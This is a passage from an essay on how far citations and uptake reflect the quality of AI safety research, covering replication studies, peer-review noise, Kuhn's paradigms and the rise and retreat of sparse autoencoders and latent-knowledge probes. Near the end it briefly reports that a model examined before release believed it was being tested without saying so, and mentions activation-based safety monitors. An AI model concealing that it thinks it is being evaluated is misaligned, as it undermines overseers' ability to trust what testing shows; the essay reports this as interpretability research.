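Matching on venue can do the most damage. Traag considers a case in which journal reviewers select papers for sound methods, but the researchers who cite them pay no attention to methods. Citations would then be related to soundness only because sound papers get into journals with more readers, so matching on journal would remove the relationship completely. Traag also cites a study in which citation counts adjusted for journal had no correlation with evaluators' judgements of the papers. Matching safety papers on acceptance at a selective conference carries the same risk.

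Very narrow topic categories cause a similar problem. Sjögårde and Didegah warn that such categories can hide real differences between fields and make papers look better in fields where the average is low. If a safety topic consists mostly of weak papers, a mediocre one will look excellent beside them.

Another approach is to predict a paper's citations from the paper itself and use the prediction in place of the actual count. *Mitigating Consequences of Prestige in Citations of Publications* (2024) does this without using features of the author or journal. But a model that learns from past citations will also learn which subjects were fashionable, so this approach corrects for the fame of authors and journals better than it corrects for fashion.

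Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group)

Suppose one of the probe's authors joins a famous lab. The author's older papers go from 10 citations a year to 25, while similar papers by people who didn't move go from 10 to 16. The estimated effect of the move is 15 − 6 = 9 citations a year. An evaluator might subtract those nine as publicity because the older papers haven't changed, but some of them reflect merit if the lab hired the author because people had just realised how good the papers were.

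The method also assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the event. Ochiai and Matsuo (2025), in *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, used it to estimate how the rise of deep learning after 2012 affected different areas of AI. They found that in most areas, deep-learning papers and other papers had not followed parallel trends beforehand. They report a 42% increase in computer vision publications, but with the assumption broken, some of that may be growth that was already under way. They also estimate that deep learning had 3.1 times the impact of interpretability research. Even a perfect estimate of this kind would compare how much activity each topic generated and wouldn't show which was worth more.

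An evaluator can discount the authors' own circle by counting citations from their colleagues, recent co-authors and fellow grant holders separately. Some of these citations may be deliberate favours, but people also naturally cite work they know. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers modestly favoured other company-funded papers, by about two percentage points. Papers with other funding, and papers with none, favoured their own kind more strongly. To be fair, an evaluator therefore has to apply the discount to every circle, including academic ones. Citations from work that seriously tests a result should still keep their full weight, because in a small field the only people able to check the result may be former colleagues of its authors.

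We can't tell how much of what these corrections remove is merit, because nobody can observe research quality directly, as Traag (2022) points out in *Citation models and research evaluation*. If a programme looks good both before and after correction, popularity probably isn't the main reason. If it looks good only before, the evaluator could pay a few experts to read its main papers without the authors' names. AI safety is a small field, so some readers will recognise the work anyway. It is therefore worth asking them to guess who wrote each paper and giving less weight to scores from those who guess correctly.

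## Whether citations track truth where truth could be checked

Researchers in psychology, economics and medicine have run enough replications (tests of the same claim with new data or a new implementation) to compare citations with something close to ground truth. If citations track truth, widely cited findings should replicate more often than rarely cited ones.

Replication is itself an imperfect check. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues repeated studies from 164 papers as part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. They counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect (one unlikely to arise by chance alone) in the original direction, and 49% of the papers replicated by that standard. Under twelve other definitions of success, the rate ranged from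 29% to 75%.

A replication can fail through bad luck or an unnoticed difference in method, or succeed by repeating the original mistake. A team that tested the hypothetical lie-detecting probe only on hesitantly worded lies would confirm the first result and miss the flaw. Random errors of this kind weaken correlations, so citations could track truth more closely than they track replication results.

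### Citations and failed replications

The best-known result is that findings that fail to replicate are cited more than those that replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, combined three projects that had repeated experiments from 80 papers: 41 in psychology, 18 in economics and 21 in the general science journals *Nature* and *Science*. Half of the 80 failed to replicate.

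Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated, and 153 more in total by the end of 2019. The article's phrase "16 times more per year" is easy to misread as a sixteenfold difference. The gap is still large, since papers in *Nature* and *Science* averaged about 40 citations a year at the time, and those in the leading psychology journals averaged between three and six.

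The gap didn't change significantly after the failed replications came out. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of later citations of the failed papers acknowledged the failure or mentioned mixed evidence. Part of the reason is that papers take time to write and publish. In economics the share rose from 2% in the first year they checked to 14% in the second. But it then fell to 9%, and in psychology it was 7% four years after the replications appeared.

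This fits poorly with Hull's argument that researchers who rely on a faulty result will trace the fault and expose it. Here other people had already exposed the fault, and most later authors either didn't know or didn't mention it. But his argument covers only people who relied on the finding, so this result gives more reason to doubt plain citation counts than to doubt heavier kinds of use.

### A larger study with a weaker result

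In *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, Dougherty and Horne (2022) compared citations with three checks and found almost no relationship.

A program called statcheck checked 45,144 articles in psychology and neuroscience for statistical errors by recalculating the significance of results from the reported numbers. In about 12.6% of the articles, at least one error changed whether a result counted as significant, and most of these errors made a result look significant when it wasn't. Articles with such an error averaged 52 citations, and the rest averaged 47. But a paper that reports more tests has more chances to contain an error, and once Dougherty and Horne allowed for the number of tests, the year and the subject, citations no longer predicted the error rate. Citations were also nearly unrelated to how strongly the data in a paper supported its claims.

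The check closest to truth used 190 replications, of which 80 had succeeded. Dougherty and Horne estimated how the odds of success changed with the logarithm of a paper's citations. When they used citations alone, the estimate was 0.068, with a 95% interval from −0.141 to 0.281. If the logarithms are natural ones, ten times as many citations multiply the odds by

exp(0.068 × ln 10) = 1.17

A paper with an even chance of replicating would have an estimated 54% chance if it had ten times the citations (interval 42% to 66%). When the model also included the journal's impact factor and the number of authors, the estimate rose to 63% (interval 49% to 76%).

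Dougherty and Horne conclude that the data strongly favour no effect, based on a Bayes factor of 13 to 1 or more. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The ratio depends partly on how large an effect the rival hypothesis allows for, since a hypothesis that gives too much weight to very large effects predicts the data poorly when the true effect is small. The intervals are more useful to an evaluator. They rule out citations as a reliable sign of truth, but not a modest positive link.

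The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The projects that Dougherty and Horne name are mostly in psychology, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also found no significant citation gap when they looked at the psychology project alone. Their largest gap was in *Nature* and *Science*. Dougherty and Horne also used logarithms of citation counts, which give heavily cited papers less weight than the average counts that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared.

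### How far to trust these samples

As with ETO's averages for safety articles, a few very famous papers could account for the gap that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found. The 40 papers that failed to replicate averaged 153 extra citations each, or about 6,100 in total. Three papers with 2,000 extra citations each would account for nearly all of that, even if the other 37 were cited no more than the papers that replicated. The result held across 36 alternative statistical models, which is some reassurance, but 40 failed papers is still a small sample.

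Small samples also make it hard to establish that there is no relationship. The margin of error on a correlation close to zero is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of papers. That gives about 0.22 for 80 papers and 0.15 for 190, so either sample could easily miss a true correlation of 0.1.

Another objection is that researchers like to try to replicate surprising claims, which tend to be both widely cited and false, so a collection of replications would contain too many widely cited studies that failed to replicate. This applies to some of the projects in Dougherty and Horne's data, where researchers chose what to replicate. It applies much less to the data of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, who deliberately used projects with set rules about which journals and years to cover.

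Surprise could still explain why papers that fail to replicate are cited more. In a separate analysis of 100 psychology studies, Dougherty and Horne found that more surprising findings tended to replicate less often, although the evidence was not clear-cut. If surprise causes both the citations and the failures, citations don't make a paper less accurate, but an evaluator who looks only at citation counts would still be misled.

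### Highly cited medical trials

Results in medicine are more favourable. In *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024) looked for replications of 89 studies of medical treatments that each had more than 2,000 citations. They accepted only larger or stronger studies of the same treatment, condition, comparison and outcome, and found them for 24 of the 89. Twenty of the 24 (83%) replicated, and the original studies had not systematically exaggerated the effects.

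Earlier analyses of highly cited medical research had found lower replication rates. Among studies that somebody had tried to replicate, 59% held up in a 2005 analysis by Ioannidis and 37% in a later one on psychiatry. Much of the difference comes from what each analysis included. Several of the failures in the 2005 analysis were observational studies that randomised trials later contradicted. When da Costa and colleagues left out the observational studies and looked only at statistical significance, the 2005 rate was 87%, the same as in their own analysis.

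So a medical evaluator who trusted these famous trials would usually have been right. It is less clear that their high citation counts were a sign of their reliability. Most of the 89 were large randomised trials, and 80 appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Rarely cited trials of the same size and design might replicate just as often, but the study included none for comparison. Within the sample, the studies that replicated had a median of 337 citations a year and those that didn't had a median of 368, but this comparison shows very little because only four studies failed to replicate.

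The contrast with psychology suggests that the meaning of a high citation count depends on a field's methods. Widely cited work is fairly safe to trust when most of it consists of large, registered experiments. Someone judging a safety paper can check for these strengths directly, for instance by looking at how many models the team tested and whether they committed to an analysis in advance.

### Other signs of credibility

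The SCORE programme collected many candidates for a better sign of truth than citations. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) compared measures of whether a result could be repeated with other possible indicators of credibility. The median absolute correlation was 0.08, with a range of 0.01 to 0.55. The median summarises many pairs of measures, so it isn't a figure for citations in particular.

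Even different ways of repeating a result agreed poorly. A result is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same answer. Economics had nearly the highest rate of reproducibility, at 70%, but the lowest rate of replication with new data, at 43%. In education, the reproducibility rate was 25% and the replication rate was 63%. The estimates for single disciplines are very uncertain, but they show why rerunning a safety paper's code can't replace testing its claim on a new model.

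People who read the papers predicted replication better than most indicators did. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), two groups of human forecasters correctly predicted 76% and 78% of replication results. About half the papers replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The figures come from each group's best-performing measure, so they somewhat overstate the forecasters' accuracy. Three automated systems built for the programme could not consistently predict the results.

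Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data support the same conclusion. Before the replications, experts in the field had bet on which findings would hold up, and they predicted well. The papers they had least confidence in were also cited more, so citation counts didn't reflect what the experts knew about which findings were sound. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether a result is true would probably learn more from a few hours of several experts' time than from a citation count.

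### Citations and expert scores

Expert judgement is the most common check in fields where few people repeat studies. Experts can share a mistake, so their judgement doesn't prove that a finding is true, but it has produced the most favourable evidence for citations.

The largest body of this evidence comes from the UK's national research assessment, where Thelwall and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.5 for single articles. This is a much stronger result than any of the replication studies produced. It rests on tens of thousands of articles, so a small group of famous papers could not explain it.

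A correlation is easier to judge as a probability. If scores and the logarithms of citation counts both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that a paper in the more cited half had a 67% chance of being in the better-scored half.

Some of the agreement may come from assessors having seen the citations. *A memory-theoretic account of citation propagation* (Dougherty, Illingworth and Nguyen, 2024) reports an average correlation of 0.50 for UK panels with access to citation data and 0.17 for panels without it. With a correlation of 0.17, the 67% chance falls to 55%. All the assessors could also see which journal had published each article.

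The difference between 0.50 and 0.17 could also arise without bias, if panels have access to citation data because citations are a better guide to quality in their fields. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give citation data to a random half of the assessors within one field.

Assessors also score articles partly for significance, which includes influence on other researchers. A widely used paper should score well on significance whether or not its findings are true. The UK results are therefore good evidence that citations reflect experts' overall judgements of quality, but weaker evidence that they reflect rigour.

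Experts who judge papers before citations accumulate agree much less with the later counts. Dougherty and colleagues describe a study in which chemists picked the most significant articles from an issue of a leading chemistry journal. The chemists' choices correlated at only 0.19 with the articles' citation counts 13 years after publication.

### Reviewers' scores in machine learning

A similar study was done in machine learning, which is closer to most AI safety research. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the programme of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and had two independent committees review about a tenth of the submissions. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) examined how the papers had fared since.

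The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Their average scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.55. After correcting for some reviewers being harsher than others, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from personal opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

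Scores this noisy limit how strongly anything can correlate with them. If two committees' scores correlate at 0.55, then even a perfect measure of the quality both were trying to judge would correlate with either committee's scores at only √0.55, or 0.74. If citations correlated with that quality at 0.30, they would correlate with either committee's scores at about 0.22.

Cortes and Lawrence then compared the scores with the logarithm of each paper's citations. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05, so it could easily be zero. They also found where 680 rejected papers were eventually published, and among these, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

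That may be right, but there was another reason to expect a link among the rejected papers. A paper that narrowly missed acceptance was more likely than one rejected by a wide margin to get into another good conference, where more people would see and cite it. The accepted papers all appeared at the same conference, so this couldn't have affected them.

### Why accepted papers show weaker correlations

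Restriction of range is a statistical reason to also expect a low correlation among accepted papers. The conference accepted about 23% of submissions, so the accepted papers' scores were all fairly high and close together. Other influences on citations, such as the topic or a famous author, easily outweigh small differences in score.

If acceptance depends only on the score, the correlation within the accepted group is

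r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

where r is the correlation among all submissions and u is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the accepted papers' scores divided by that of all the scores. If scores follow a bell curve and the top 23% get in, u is about 0.48. The same formula works for the rejected papers, with u at about 0.74.

| Correlation among all submissions | Among the rejected 77% | Among the accepted 23% |
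|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The correlation is lower among the accepted papers in every row, although these calculations assume that reviewers judge strong and weak papers equally well. Part of the contrast that Cortes and Lawrence found is therefore to be expected. Given its margin of error, their result for accepted papers is compatible with a correlation from zero to about 0.3 among all submissions, while a correlation of 0.5 is very unlikely.

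In practice, the programme chairs also discussed papers before deciding, so acceptance didn't depend strictly on a score cut-off. This weakens the effect in the table but adds a different one. A paper with mediocre scores got in only if somebody saw another merit in it, and that merit may have brought it citations later.

Selecting papers on two merits at once can even reverse a relationship. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers, and interesting papers are no more likely to be sound than dull ones: 25 are interesting and sound, 25 are interesting but unsound, 25 are dull but sound, and 25 are dull and unsound. The editors reject only the last group. Among the published papers, all the dull ones are sound but only half the interesting ones are. If interesting papers get more citations, citations will be a sign of unsoundness in that journal, although they were not among the submissions.

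Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that their result arises because editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence for more interesting findings. They couldn't test this because they had no data on the papers that journals rejected.

Selection therefore limits how far these findings apply to AI safety. Much safety research first appears as preprints and forum posts, which no journal has to accept, so the reversal that journals can produce may be weaker or absent. It can return if an evaluator considers only papers from a selective conference. A funder who compares citations with expert scores among its own grant holders will also tend to find a weak correlation, because it has already rejected the applicants it thought were worst. Before deciding that citations are useless, the funder could include some of the rejected applicants' work in the comparison.

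### Importance instead of truth

Defenders of citations can accept all of this and reply that citations are meant to measure importance rather than truth. On this view, a false finding can be important if it leads people to run better experiments.

Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, treat citations as a measure of interest and say that citations don't predict whether a result will replicate. Many of their colleagues seem to agree. At a symposium on replication, Lewandowsky and Oberauer asked 102 people whether a rarely cited or a widely cited study was more likely to replicate, other things being equal. On a continuous scale between the two, 57% marked the exact middle and 29% leaned towards the widely cited study. When the choice was between a small sample and a large one, 72% leaned towards the large one.

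Dougherty and Horne found that papers in journals with higher impact factors had, if anything, slightly weaker evidence. They argue that publishing novel work doesn't excuse prestigious journals for weak evidence, because a surprising claim is less likely to be true to begin with and so needs stronger evidence than an ordinary one.

The 12% figure also counts against the defence that people cite failed findings as instructive mistakes. Papers citing them for that reason would usually mention the mistake. Most of the citing papers didn't, which suggests that their authors still believed the finding or hadn't checked it.

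Interest is useful, however, for deciding what to check. Lewandowsky and Oberauer simulated a research community that runs 100 experiments, about nine of which look for a real effect. Under the usual statistical standards, an experiment has an 80% chance of producing a significant result if the effect is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. The community therefore gets about 12 significant results, of which 7 are real and 5 are false.

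In the simulation, the community runs about 12 more experiments if every team must replicate its results before publishing. It runs about ten fewer if teams publish at once and others replicate only highly cited results, and it confirms just as many real effects that people care about. This saves experiments because nobody checks results that go unused. The saving doesn't require interesting results to be true more often, and in the simulation they aren't.

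The plan works only if people hear about the failures. Lewandowsky and Oberauer propose that journals publish new findings provisionally, ban citing them for about a year, and publicly withdraw those that fail. No such system exists for AI safety, and a year is a long time in a field where many models pass their peak use within two years. A funder can still apply the main idea. If it can pay for five independent reimplementations, it should spend most of that money on results that other researchers and companies already rely on, because errors in those would do the most damage.

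## Judging uptake in a field without agreed standards

AI safety researchers often disagree about whether a study asked the right question, which affects what we can infer from their use of one another's work. Psychologists who repeat a study, by contrast, mostly agree on what question it asked.

### Science before a paradigm

The word "preparadigmatic" comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. Kuhn thought that a mature science relies on a paradigm, a set of shared theories, tools and values centred on a few achievements that everyone in the field admires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that these achievements give scientists new puzzles, suggest how to solve them, and set the standard for judging a solution. A young science has no such standard, and its competing schools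 start from different assumptions and spend much of their effort arguing about fundamentals. This ends when one school wins over many of its rivals by impressively solving problems they also care about.

If Kuhn is right, an evaluator should separate use inside a school from use outside it. People inside the school already accept the assumptions behind a result. Rivals who use it do so despite disagreeing about much else, so use by a few rivals can be better evidence of its value than use by many followers.

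*Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, a 2024 forum post, applies Kuhn's idea of paradigms to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the step-by-step computations inside a neural network. It cites a thought experiment about using popular interpretability techniques on a microprocessor. Engineers understand the chip completely, yet techniques such as disabling one part at a time don't reveal how it works.

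John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is gloomier in *The Field of AI Alignment*. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would develop a paradigm, but has largely given up because researchers drift towards easy problems. One newcomer might spend months on a very hard problem, correctly conclude that the work is going nowhere, and quit. Another might pick an easier problem, get modest results, and keep their motivation and funding. Over time, the literature fills with easy work, whether or not it matters.

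The selection effect doesn't depend on whether the field is working on the wrong problems, which the essay mostly assumes without argument. When many people can make progress on a problem, they will write many papers that cite one another. The newcomer who quit may have learned something important but left nothing to cite.

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, disagrees about interpretability, arguing that the field has had a paradigm all along because it took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with artificial neural networks. Sharkey grants that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it preparadigmatic.

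This dispute matters less to an evaluator than one might expect. In Kuhn's account, scientists who share a paradigm don't test its guiding theories, and they ignore or explain away awkward results for as long as they can. Interpretability researchers may therefore hold assumptions that few of them have tested, whether most of the field shares the same ones, as it would if Sharkey is right, or each school has its own.

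### How much a school's agreement is worth

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a research school's new method detects what its inventors say it detects, and every follow-up paper scores the method on the same test. If the test is sound, a follow-up succeeds 80% of the time when the method works and 40% of the time when it doesn't. But there is a 30% chance that the test is flawed, in which case follow-ups succeed 80% of the time whether or not the method works.

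One success raises the probability that the method works from 50% to 61%. Five raise it to 76% and ten to 77%, but more successes in papers from the same school would leave it there, because a flawed test would also keep producing successes. If the test were known to be sound, five successes would raise the probability to 97%. One success on a different test, equally informative and known to be sound, would raise it from 77% to 87%.

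A school can also keep up a high citation count by itself. If forty researchers each write two papers a year, and each paper cites five of the school's papers, they produce 400 citations a year without any outside readers. Discounting citations from colleagues and co-authors won't catch all of these, since members of a school may never have worked together. An evaluator also has to ask which users share the school's assumption.

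Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found signs of a large division between safety and ethics researchers. Safety researchers, as they use the term, worry mostly about losing control of powerful systems, and ethics researchers about present harms such as bias. They selected 6,442 papers from the proceedings of 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, classified them by keywords and mapped who had written papers together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community.

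Some of that figure results from how Roytburg and Miller classified authors. They labeled authors by their papers, so two people who wrote all their papers together automatically received the same label. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers had also done some work in both safety and ethics. Chains of co-authorship are better evidence of separation. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, a real but modest difference from the 21.5% connected when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

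Co-authorship doesn't show who reads or cites whom, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. Ethics researchers may also ignore a safety result simply because they are working on something else, so their lack of interest doesn't count against it. A lack of uptake is more informative when two communities study the same thing. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe how the mechanistic interpretability community grew up alongside an older community of language-processing researchers who also study what happens inside models. If a method spreads through one of these communities and the other sees no use for it, an evaluator should find out why.

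### The rise of sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers have written unusually frankly about what happened to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a method for splitting a network's internal activity into parts that people can read.

As a network processes text or an image, each of its artificial neurons outputs a number called an activation. Researchers had hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, but a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a pattern across many of them.

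An SAE is a second, smaller-scale model trained to undo this. It rewrites a list of activations x as a weighted sum of fixed patterns:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a pattern the SAE has learned, and each f, which is never negative, measures how strongly that pattern is present. In the original version, training minimises

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

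The second part penalises the SAE for using many patterns at once, so nearly all the f values are zero for any one piece of text. A larger λ makes them sparser but worsens the reconstruction. Researchers then look at the texts that most strongly activate each pattern, or latent, and give it a name such as "Einstein". Training does not check whether the network itself uses that concept.

Sharkey traces the spread of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a 2022 study of superposition. By the end of 2023, two teams, one of them at Anthropic, had reported SAE latents that each seemed to represent a single concept. Someone judging the method by its uptake would have concluded that SAEs found real structure in networks, which has held up fairly well.

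Use of the method grew quickly in 2024. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic research on them. Members of the team presented an improved version at a leading conference (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*). The team also released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma models. On the website Neuronpedia, anyone could type in a sentence and see which latents activated.

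By the end of 2024, competing companies were extending sparse autoencoders (SAEs), free tools were available, and a stream of papers had fixed faults in the method. By almost any measure of uptake, SAEs were among the most successful ideas in interpretability. But many of those papers measured progress by the method's own standard, which was better reconstruction from fewer latents. Few tested whether SAEs did anything useful better than a simpler method could.

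In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues) noted that earlier successes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) each came from a single detailed example, with comparisons of varying rigour, and that there were surprisingly few negative results. The team's *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern that helps to explain why there were so few. SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but the advantage vanished once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative, so a team that stopped at the first stage would have published a success.

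### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

The following month, Google DeepMind's team published its own results in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The team reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious safety goals, they should already make something new possible.

The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in requests to a Gemma model. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test requests used unfamiliar jailbreaks, and some harmless ones looked harmful. Linear probes trained on the model's activations were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 latents did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar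 data, and retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

Smith and colleagues said this experiment alone wouldn't have changed their plans. But other teams had found SAEs disappointing for steering models and for removing knowledge from them, and most of the successes with clear comparisons were in niche settings. Smith's team gave basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it.

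These negative results are less independent than they look, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both Kantamneni's study and Google DeepMind's. But both researchers had put a lot of work into SAEs, and people seldom publish evidence against their own programme without good reason.

In the spring of 2025, citation counts alone would have given no sign of trouble with SAEs, since critical papers add to the count too. The change was immediately visible in companies' priorities, but an observer might have wrongly concluded from it that SAEs were useless. Smith and colleagues said they weren't, and had used SAEs to find formatting quirks in their data that would have misled the detectors. They added that simpler methods could probably have found the quirks too, given more time.

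By June, Sharkey thought the field had entered what Kuhn would call a crisis, finally brought on by Google DeepMind's results. Unsolved problems had been accumulating for some time. For instance, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) showed that an "Einstein" latent breaks down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so SAEs hadn't found a network's basic building blocks. Sharkey was developing a rival method, which gave him a reason to see a crisis, but many teams had reported the problems he listed.

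### What defenders say, and where SAEs stand now

SAEs can be useful without finding basic building blocks, as Leask and colleagues point out. A defender can also object to Google DeepMind's choice of task. Linear probes need labelled examples of what they detect, so they suit a test of detecting harmful intent. SAEs need no labels, which makes them better suited to noticing something nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues accept much of this, and were most hopeful about using SAEs to explore mysterious failures. That kind of use is hard to score, so defenders may struggle to show that it works.

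In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a broader change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes their team's move from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical forum post, objects that anyone who judges interpretability against simpler methods will keep whatever beats those methods and drop work that produces understanding. This worry is reasonable for long-term research, but it also makes the case for such research very hard to test, and people had already invested heavily in SAEs for two years. An observer at the end of 2025 would have concluded that one of the main backers of SAEs had lost faith in the larger project of reverse-engineering networks.

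*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a different way to read activations. One language model describes an activation in ordinary words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked its findings with independent methods.

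Like SAEs, the new method passes activations through a readable bottleneck, but it uses sentences instead of latents. Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the critical study of SAEs, was one of its lead authors. A month later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described SAEs as "a valuable tool" and presented a new version, although the new method and Kantamneni's role in it could have suggested that SAEs were superseded. In November, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still listed SAEs among its tools, next to methods that put activations into words.

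On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks and now favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic runs monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text, although the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. An observer today would conclude that SAEs survive as one tool among several, but that two of their most important backers have given up the more ambitious aim that justified much of the investment.

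Even that may not be the final verdict, because superposition is itself in dispute. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the best-known evidence for it. In an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had also believed in superposition, calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up for language models, hundreds of papers on SAEs will have focused on superposition when the problem was mostly something else, and their citations to one another would not have shown this.

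The useful evidence came from direct comparisons with simpler methods. A funder could probably have paid for a small comparison in 2024, when the number of follow-up papers made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look safest to fund.

### Latent knowledge

In the well-known paper *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find what a model internally treats as true without giving the method any correct answers. This matters for safety because people won't always know the answers.

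They turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then trained a probe to give the two statements probabilities p₊ and p₋ by minimising the average of

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first part is zero only if the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1, as they should. The second part stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

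Within about a year, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind showed that the formula doesn't single out knowledge. A probe can get a perfect score by tracking any property that splits the questions into two groups, such as whether they mention an animal. If it gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 for every animal question, and the reverse for the rest, its score is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + 0² = 0, which is perfect, even though it doesn't track which answers are correct. In one experiment, they added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of each prompt, and the probe often learned to detect the word instead of the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that such probes also generalised badly in very basic ways, for instance to negated statements.

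In early 2023, an observer could reasonably have taken the paper's quick uptake as a sign that it had found a way to read a model's beliefs. Many later citations come from people who wanted to solve the same problem or explain why the paper's solution fell short. Arb Research still listed the search for latent knowledge as an active line of research in 2025, even though confidence in that solution had fallen. A funder therefore has a strong case for rewarding the paper for setting a good problem, but a company doesn't have a strong case for using the probe as a lie detector.

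### Reading abandonment

When use of a result appears to fall, an evaluator should first check whether people have stopped using it. A leading team can stop using a method years before its citations drop. A method's share of new papers can also fall because the field has grown, even if its number of users stays the same.

If use really has fallen, the next step is to date the fall and list what happened in the year or so before it. What former users did next is often more helpful than what they wrote at the time, though both help, because people may not know or admit why they lost interest. The most common reasons for losing interest leave different evidence.

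| Reason | Evidence for it | What an evaluator can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Independent tests of the main claim failed, and former users cite them | The claim is probably false, but the tools or data may still be useful |
| Superseded | Former users kept the same goal and moved to a method that won direct comparisons | The work was sound enough to compete, and may have led to its replacement |
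| Too costly | Former users mention computing or labour, and richer groups carry on | Little about truth, and use may return if costs fall |
| Out of fashion | Use fell without new evidence, and former users moved to a newly popular topic | Very little about truth or usefulness |
| Its people left | Use fell after a few departures or the end of a grant | Little about truth, though few outsiders can have depended on the work |

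Companies have additional reasons not to use good work, such as the harm it might do to a product, so the same checks are needed when they abandon a line of work.

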